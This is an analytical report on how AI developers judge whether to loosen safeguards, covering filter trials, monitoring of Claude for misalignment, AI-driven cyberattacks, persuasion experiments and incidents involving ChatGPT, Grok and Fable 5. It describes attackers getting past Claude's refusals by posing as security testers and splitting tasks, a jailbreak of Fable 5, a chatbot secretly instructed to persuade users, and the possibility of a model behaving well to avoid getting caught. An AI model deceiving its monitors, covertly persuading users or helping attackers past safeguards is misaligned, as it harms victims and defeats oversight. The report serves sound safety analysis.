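A staggered rollout puts people at risk who never agreed to take part, such as victims of fraud, who, unlike users, have not accepted any terms of service. The developer can limit the harm by starting with a small group, deciding in advance how many cases will make it stop, and compensating victims where it can. Starting with the most trustworthy customers is safer, but it has the same weakness as the contractor evidence, because their behaviour may not resemble other customers'. Delay can also do harm if the group still under the old rules includes hospitals that need help securing their computers.

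The most precise design randomises the classifier's cut-off, the score above which it blocks a request. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and normally blocks those above 0.6. In the trial, accounts are randomly assigned different cut-offs, 0.5 for some and 0.7 for others. Requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7 are then alike on average, but only accounts with the higher cut-off get answers to them. If those accounts are no more likely to show misuse later, blocking in that range is probably achieving little.

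The developer should randomise by account, not by message. If each message had a 50% chance of getting through, someone who sent the same request five times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one answer.

Medical researchers accept random assignment when they don't know which treatment is better. By the same standard, a developer may randomise blocking only where it is unsure whether blocking does more good than harm. That covers borderline requests, such as a question about malware that could come from a student or a thief. It excludes requests for ways to make a virus more contagious, which the developer should keep blocking for everyone. A successful trial can therefore justify moving the filter's cut-off a little, but it provides no evidence about removing the filter, because the trial never included the most dangerous requests.

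## Whether experience with earlier models carries over to stronger ones

Even a well-run trial tests only one model, and developers replace their models every few months. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by early April it had given selected customers a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that loosens a safeguard will therefore usually apply the looser rule to models that did not exist when it gathered its evidence.

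### How a record goes out of date

Harm may rise much faster than ability from one model to the next, because many attacks consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. All ten succeed in 0.6^10 of attempts, or 0.6%. If a hundred groups each try once in a year, there is a 55% chance that all of them fail, so the developer may well have a clean record. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts, and one at 95% succeeds in 60%. These models look only moderately different on a test of single steps, but between the weakest and the strongest, the hundred groups would go from fewer than one success a year on average to about sixty. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the jump may come at lower levels of ability than in this example.

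People also learn to get more from a model that hasn't changed. They write better instructions or build software that gives the model tools and splits a long job into parts. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later do with a model. Its framework also calls for a new assessment if letting customers retrain a model or publishing its weights makes the old assessment out of date.

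Attackers may also be slow to adopt a tool. A criminal group that already makes money has little reason to rebuild its methods around AI until someone else shows that it works. A first year with little misuse may therefore mean only that few people had tried yet.

A developer can allow for all this by discounting old evidence. Let s be the probability that the new model resembles the old one in whatever kept the record clean. Then

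estimate for the new model = s × (estimate for the old model) + (1 − s) × (estimate with no record).

In the earlier example, five clean years lowered the estimated probability of danger from 0.20 to about 0.04. The estimate for the new model is about 0.06 if s is 0.9, and 0.12 if s is 0.5. If the new model's abilities would also have raised the estimate made without any record from 0.20 to 0.40, an s of 0.5 gives 0.22, which is higher than the developer's original estimate.

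How far a clean record with earlier models carries over to a stronger one depends on why the record was clean. If people failed to do harm because the earlier models were too weak to help them, the record loses its value when a stronger model arrives. If they failed because they couldn't get a material that no model supplies, the record may stay useful for several generations of models.

### The continuity argument

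In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic made a careful case that experience with Opus 4.5 carried over to Opus 4.6. The argument covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, but not misuse by people. Anthropic reasoned that customers and staff had used Opus 4.5 so widely, including for high-stakes work, that they would probably have seen warning signs if it had consistently pursued such goals, and they had seen none. Because Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, Anthropic thought it was unlikely to be dramatically different, and that testing would probably have caught a smaller change for the worse.

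Anthropic added that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and that nobody could use it to declare all future models safe. It works only if the developer has already deployed a model with similar training, that model was not dramatically less capable than the new one, and people looked hard for problems in it and found none.

Many clean records fail the last of these conditions, but Anthropic could show that it had done some searching for problems. For more than 90% of its employees, an automated supervisor checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands Claude carried out for them. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read about 20 of the remaining transcripts. In a test on 187 artificial cases of subtle sabotage, the supervisor caught 91%. Anthropic also estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers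 were looking for serious misalignment in its released models at any time.

A supervisor that sees a small share of actions can easily miss a single bad one, but it would probably catch a model that misbehaves all the time. Anthropic therefore called its case weaker for misbehaviour that appears only in unusual situations. It also admitted that a model might behave well for months to avoid getting caught. It thought this very unlikely for current models, because earlier, clumsier attempts would have revealed the problem.

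Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published that April, says that Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. The company therefore gave the continuity argument less weight, though it still counted it as some evidence, and rated the overall risk very low but higher than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report on an unreleased model. The company was less confident in that assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. A developer in that position can't easily tell whether a new model is close enough to the old one for the continuity argument to apply.

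For misuse by people, the argument also requires that users' methods and motives have stayed roughly the same. A developer controls how it trains two models, and similar training is a reason to expect similar behaviour, but the developer doesn't control what criminals learn between releases. The argument is strongest when a developer offers the same kinds of customers a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Under OpenAI's framework, which applies the same idea to test results, a model derived from one that fell below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable.

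Past harm also affects which dangers a company tracks. When choosing which threats to prioritise, Anthropic gives less weight to kinds of attack that have been rare or have done little damage, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern. This exception matters a lot for cyberattacks, where AI changed the pattern within two years.

### Cyberattacks, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft published findings on the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups had used its models to translate technical papers, look up public information, fix code and draft text probably meant for phishing. OpenAI concluded that its models offered them "only limited, incremental capabilities". Virtualization Review (2024) reported that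 Microsoft had not yet seen any particularly novel technique that relied on AI.

This was better evidence than an ordinary clean record, because investigators had seen what capable attackers asked for, and outside experts who tested GPT-4 had separately reached the same conclusion. There is little reason to think OpenAI was wrong about the models it had at the time.

Nineteen months later, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value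 to spies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes.

The attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. They used mostly ordinary open-source tools, but built software that connected those tools to Claude and kept track of the operation. Much of the gain therefore came from how they used the model, which a test of the model alone could have missed. Claude also made mistakes that slowed them down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

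By September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. The change is clear in how attackers avoid detection. In 2024 the Iranian group had asked OpenAI's models about common ways for malware to escape notice. In 2026 a group linked to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic found that this group had targeted more than 20 organisations. Criminals had made similar progress. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

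These reports show that attackers in 2026 were doing things with AI that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had found in 2024. They can't show how much cybercrime grew overall, because Anthropic sees only its own platform and chose its most notable cases, and because a company that investigates more will find more.

Suppose a developer had loosened its cyber safeguards in March 2024 because of the record to that point. If the change had only let GPT-4 answer more security questions, it would probably have done little harm, since attackers gained little from the model that they couldn't get elsewhere. It would also have helped some defenders whose legitimate requests models were refusing.

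Dropping cyberattacks as a risk category would have been a much worse mistake. A developer that stopped testing for cyber ability would not have seen it grow, and one that stopped investigating misuse might have heard about the 2025 campaign only from its victims. Anthropic's detection systems flagged the campaign's sustained activity, and over the next ten days the company banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated a model Critical for the first time because of its cyber ability.

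The attackers got as far as they did with safeguards in place, so loosening those safeguards would have added only the harm they prevented, which nobody has measured. OpenAI did not treat the 2024 findings as a reason to relax. It wrote that sophisticated groups' use of its models can signal practices that may later become widespread, and this proved correct.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI did drop a different category, persuasion. Its original safety framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, because a very persuasive model might help someone swing an election or run an effective propaganda campaign. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion. The company had promised not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), so a rating one level higher could have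 blocked a release.

The version of 15 April 2025 replaced this arrangement with the five criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit them, citing its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or enormous economic damage. It did not say whether persuasion met the other four criteria: plausible, measurable, new, and immediate or impossible to remedy. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

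When OpenAI announced the new framework, it said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, which forbid manipulating people's political views. It would also restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. In the same revision, OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories, but it made them a "research category" and promised to keep working on ways to measure the danger. It did not give persuasion that status, although it said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI would no longer assess models for persuasion risk before release.

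Critics objected to the timing of the change as well as its substance. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake to make the change while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said it ignored people for whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, such as children and those under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing it.

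A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with persuasion. The researcher said persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a model helping with a weapon or a cyberattack.

OpenAI's stated reason for the change concerns the size of the possible harm, which does not depend on how much misuse occurs in a given year. The company did not cite a benign record. Its framework links to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), but only to show that the company investigates misuse. That report describes actors, apparently from China, who used or tried to use AI models to write anti-American articles in Spanish.

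OpenAI could have pointed to some reassuring evidence from the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of 78 election deepfakes from around the world were not meant to deceive. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, though they attributed this mainly to a lack of data on how such material affects votes. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year and had not seen AI help any of them build a viral audience.

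The lack of data on votes weakens this evidence, because a small effect on voters could have gone unnoticed. The 2024 record was also mostly about fake images and mass-produced posts. It included little about long one-on-one arguments between a chatbot and a person, where later research has found models are most persuasive.

### What later experiments found

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked whether chatbots could persuade large numbers of voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigning. They distinguished whether people receive a message from whether they accept it. Evidence soon emerged that people accept chatbots' messages more readily than doubters had thought. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment in which a chat of about six minutes moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala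 Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. Some earlier research had found models no more persuasive than standard campaign methods, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed campaign advertisements.

The strongest evidence about ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

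| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after coaching that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

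The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and speed. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Without the limits, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under them. The total number of claims predicted how much people's views shifted better than the number of accurate claims did.

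In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

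The experiments are still evidence against assuming that persuasive models only do what skilled people could already do. They are also relevant to OpenAI's test of whether a risk is new, because a model can hold thousands of such conversations at once for very little money. But the participants were paid, so the results don't show how many people would have such a conversation without payment.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the service, some participants got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject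 came up naturally and at most once per conversation. The others got an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have changed the result by an estimated 21 percentage points and the covert argument by an estimated 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

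Part of the reason is that the covert argument reached few people. After five weeks, only a third of those assigned to it had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the service, and by the end 60% had encountered it. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so limited reach accounts for roughly a twofold difference. The remaining fivefold difference comes from the message itself. The sentences that mentioned the policy totaled about 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and people who had more such conversations were not more persuaded.

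Although the persuasion was mild, people who used the covert version were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

The researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, the model had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study, all of which may have made it harder.

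The result is reassuring about a company secretly using its own chatbot against its users, but less so about the outsiders whom OpenAI's usage policy is meant to stop. A political campaign or a fraudster can openly start a conversation on the subject by text message instead of waiting for it to come up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle, and that some let volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters. Neither experiment measured how many people would reply to an AI and keep talking.

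Neither experiment shows a route to thousands of deaths, so OpenAI's decision is still consistent with its definition of severe harm. The anonymous researcher was partly right about testing. Researchers can measure persuasion in a short conversation fairly precisely, but that measurement overstated the effect of covert persuasion in ordinary use about tenfold. A field experiment gives a better estimate, but it takes three months, which is longer than Anthropic took to get from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

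Whether these results carry over to stronger models depends on which limit matters, persuasiveness or reach. The finding that covert mentions persuade few people could stop holding if a stronger model learned to persuade more people in 54 words. Reach depends more on what people choose to discuss. In the last week of September 2026, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. That share could rise without any new model, so a developer that relies on it would have to keep measuring it.

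## Whether a mistaken loosening can be noticed and undone

Even a developer that keeps measuring will sometimes loosen a safeguard by mistake, and the harm then depends largely on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose the looser rule does h units of harm a day. If it takes D days for anyone to notice and R more days to put the safeguard back, the harm by then is

h × (D + R).

Restoring the safeguard stops new harm, but it may not repair the harm already done. A mistake is therefore minor if the harm shows quickly, the developer can restore the safeguard quickly, and the damage does not last. The earlier argument for waiting before an irreversible step relied on a strict division between reversible and irreversible steps, but most real cases fall between the two.

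### Hosted models, published weights and answers already given

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's own computers, so the developer can switch a classifier back on for everyone within hours, although retraining a model to refuse takes longer. The developer can also read its logs, except where a customer has a zero data retention agreement. The main obstacles to restoring the safeguard are that customers who have built products on the looser rule will object, and that people whose accounts the developer closes can open new ones.

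Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can release a stricter version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. It can still help those who want to add safeguards, as OpenAI did in March 2026 when it published rules for protecting teenagers, written for its open-weight safety model gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Other companies can use the rules to build their own classifiers, but someone who runs a model to misuse it will leave them out. The danger from published weights may still shrink over time, because few people would choose an old model for fraud once better ones are free.

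A developer can stop a hosted model from repeating an answer, but can't make someone who already received the answer forget it or delete their copy. How much this matters depends on how long the answer stays useful. A trick for getting past a spam filter may stop working in a month, while a method for making a virus more contagious could work for decades.

| What people have | How misuse comes to light | What the developer can restore | What remains afterwards |
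|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Logs, complaints, public posts | The whole safeguard, if it chooses to | Answers and images that people saved |
| Published weights | Only through events outside the developer's systems | Nothing on copies already downloaded | The model and whatever people make with it |
| A dangerous answer | Often only when someone uses it | The block on new answers | The information, for as long as it works |

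A company that calls a change reversible because it can turn a filter back on has dealt only with the third column.

### ChatGPT's mental-health limits and adult mode

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in a post that OpenAI would relax the restrictions it had added to ChatGPT over mental health concerns and, around December, allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. The restrictions had followed the suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued over ChatGPT, according to PhilSTAR Life's *OpenAI to allow erotica on ChatGPT for verified adults* (2025).

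Altman argued partly that the restrictions had needlessly made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. His safety argument was a single sentence. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", had new tools, and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The post gave no figures. OpenAI had commercial reasons too. Axios noted that the change could help it sell subscriptions, and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, pointed out that rivals such as xAI already offered more explicit content.

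Two weeks later, OpenAI published estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that its updated model gave unsatisfactory answers on mental health 65% to 80% less often. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, replied in a newspaper essay that the company had not previously given figures on how common such conversations were. He doubted that OpenAI had fixed the problems and asked it to show its evidence.

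That request was reasonable, because a better score on test conversations is evidence that the model improved but doesn't show whether fewer people came to harm. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15% was more than a million people a week. Many people were therefore exposed, but the effect on them is hard to see. The conversations are private, many of the people in them were already unwell, and a death among them seldom reveals whether a warmer or less cautious chatbot contributed. OpenAI might need a year to find out that it should reverse a change to ChatGPT's tone, although it could then do so in days.

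OpenAI carried out at least part of the first plan. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, with a warmer tone and more personalities to choose from. But *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was moving every user it identified as under 18 into a stricter version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. A newly announced safeguard may also work badly at first. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that protections in the teen version weren't working as promised, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

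OpenAI never launched the adult mode. It delayed the feature twice. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said one delay was to let the company work on things that mattered to more users. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The advisers had warned of unhealthy emotional attachment, and age-check errors could have given millions of minors access, according to the OECD's AI-generated incident summary, *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

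The plan depended on the age check because it replaced a ban for everyone with a barrier that only adults were meant to pass. OpenAI announced the loosening before that check was ready. It began the global rollout of its age prediction system in January 2026, a month after it had hoped to launch the feature.

By September 2026, ChatGPT's adult mode had no launch date and the chatbot still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides. Withdrawing a plan before launch avoids both D and R, but nobody then knows whether the adult mode would have done the harm its critics expected.

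### Grok and the images of January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused visible harm within days of the release of a new photo-editing feature. xAI had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025 (TechSpot). On 29 December, X, the social network Musk also owns, released a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok. The Decoder dates the surge in these edits to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Users soon found that Grok would also undress women and children in other people's photos.

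The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made just over three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

These estimates have limits, but no plausible correction would make the problem small. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the group used an AI tool to classify a sample and did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with images that Grok created from text. The figure for children comes from only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

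Noticing the problem took at most a week. On 5 January the research group AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 of Grok's images. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. X first limited the feature on 8 or 9 January by reserving it for paying users, which Engadget says merely made it a premium feature. On 14 January X blocked Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones.

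The broad restriction therefore came sixteen days after the launch, and at least nine days after outsiders had documented the harm. X ran the whole service and could have switched the feature off on any of those days. At the average pace, users would have generated about 800,000 images in just the three days between the AI Forensics report and the end of the campaign group's count. For most of this period the delay was in R, which depended on what the company was willing to do.

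D was short partly by luck, because people made and posted the images in public, where researchers could collect them. If they had used a private chat window, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's own account of its risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the three annual risk reports that X had published under EU law. None assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and considered the risk under control. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

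Governments moved more slowly than researchers. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January, and Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and it was still open in early December. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case in January and by October was deciding whether X had broken the law.

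X's restrictions didn't fully restore protection either. Grok's platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made such images even when users told it the people shown had not consented. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

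The outcry also contributed to an EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular websites for making such images were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper system for enforcing the ban.

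None of this repairs much of the harm to the people in the pictures. X said it would remove posts showing nonconsensual nudity or the sexual abuse of children. It can do that on its own site, but it can't delete copies that users saved or shared elsewhere, or undo the humiliation.

The Grok case shows how fast harm can grow on a popular hosted product, and how long a company can take to act on harm that everyone can see. But it isn't a clean example of the argument this report examines. xAI doesn't seem to have loosened a strict rule because testing went well, and Vergnolle thinks it removed some protections, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

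### OpenAI's limits on weapons and past attacks

Experience can also lead a developer to tighten safeguards. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. It would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, and would not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the limits on past attacks apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking". ChatGPT would also be able to end a conversation with someone who seemed fixated on violence, and OpenAI might pause the account if this happened several times.

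OpenAI presented the limits as part of a general effort to prevent violence. The most serious case behind that effort was a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account eight months earlier. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it and closed the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that staff had not seen the credible and imminent planning that the company's rules then required for a referral.

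In January 2026, this account would have looked like a success in OpenAI's records. An automated system had found a violation, people had reviewed it, and the company had banned the user. But the harm took eight months to appear, so any count of handled cases in January would have included one that later ended in eight deaths. The attacker had also got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police made the attacker's name public.

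OpenAI made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible some months before O'Leary's letter. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account if it found it today, but apparently nobody applied the new criteria to the old case in time. A developer that changes what it counts as dangerous should review the cases it closed under the old rule.

By September the families and others had filed 37 lawsuits in California, according to another AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the attacker used ChatGPT to help plan the shooting. The courts have not yet decided whether that is true or whether an earlier referral would have prevented the shooting.

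It is too early to judge the October limits, which were due to start within weeks. OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, so the concern is real, but that count doesn't measure how often details about past attacks helped anyone plan a new one. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT will withhold some details that people can find elsewhere online, so the limits may prevent only a small share of the harm. They will also hinder some historians, journalists and students, though people can still ask about warning signs and how attacks affected victims.

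If the limits block too much, OpenAI can remove them as easily as it added them, though its staff may have little reason to. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, and figures on harmless questions that were blocked would make it easier to tell whether the limits are too broad.

### Loosenings that caused no known trouble

Grok, the adult mode and Tumbler Ridge are well known because something went wrong or many people feared it would. A loosening that harms nobody rarely makes the news, so we can't tell from these cases how often loosening is a mistake.

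GPT-2 is probably the best example on the other side. No serious harm from the model has become widely known in the seven years since OpenAI published its full weights. OpenAI's March 2025 image policy, which let ChatGPT draw public figures but stayed strict about minors, also led to no known scandal on the scale of Grok's. This suggests that the safeguards a developer keeps can matter as much as the ones it removes.

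### Harms that give no early warning

Grok's users made so many images that the mistake was obvious within days. A developer can't count on noticing a mistake that quickly with biological weapons. Suppose a loosened filter lets a model give serious help to two people a year, and the first attack comes three years after the change. By then six people have the information. The developer may restore the filter the same afternoon and bring R almost to zero, but this only prevents the model from helping more people, and the first six still have what they learned.

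Fast correction of consumer products is therefore poor evidence that a developer could correct this kind of mistake. When a harm is rare, slow and permanent, the developer has to notice the error from earlier signs, such as requests that a stricter filter would have blocked, and someone has to act on them. Eight months before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had a warning about a person its own reviewers wanted to report.

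## Whether filters can block less without missing more misuse

If a biological attack would come too late to serve as a warning, a developer can't loosen a filter and wait to see what happens. It can still try to make the filter more accurate, so that the filter blocks fewer harmless requests (false positives) without letting through more harmful ones (false negatives). If it succeeds, it doesn't have to decide how likely an attack is. Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2026 with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable publicly released model.

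### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, but it has stricter safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told the user. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, makes both kinds of classifier error less harmful. Someone whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, and a misuser whose request isn't flagged gains only what Fable 5 can add to the weaker model's help.

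At launch, almost every biology question triggered a fallback. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that such narrow blocking was still enough because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task.

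Anthropic launched with a filter it knew was too broad, because a precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It promised to narrow the filter later. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers. Security staff also complained. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work such as incident response and basic forensics.

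Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive was lower. But the figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, and a biologist could expect a fallback in nearly every working session.

### Harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose

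Some of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic blocks ambiguous requests and also those closest to them that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this additional range the safety margin. With the margin, a harmful request is still blocked if the classifier mistakes it for a slightly more innocent one.

The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request just past the classifier will usually unlock something in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a case, in which Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one instance, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded on 12 June by barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models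 for everyone.

Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. It said the researchers had reached only the safety margin. It still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic therefore tightened its cyber filter before loosening it, even though it considered the bypass minor.

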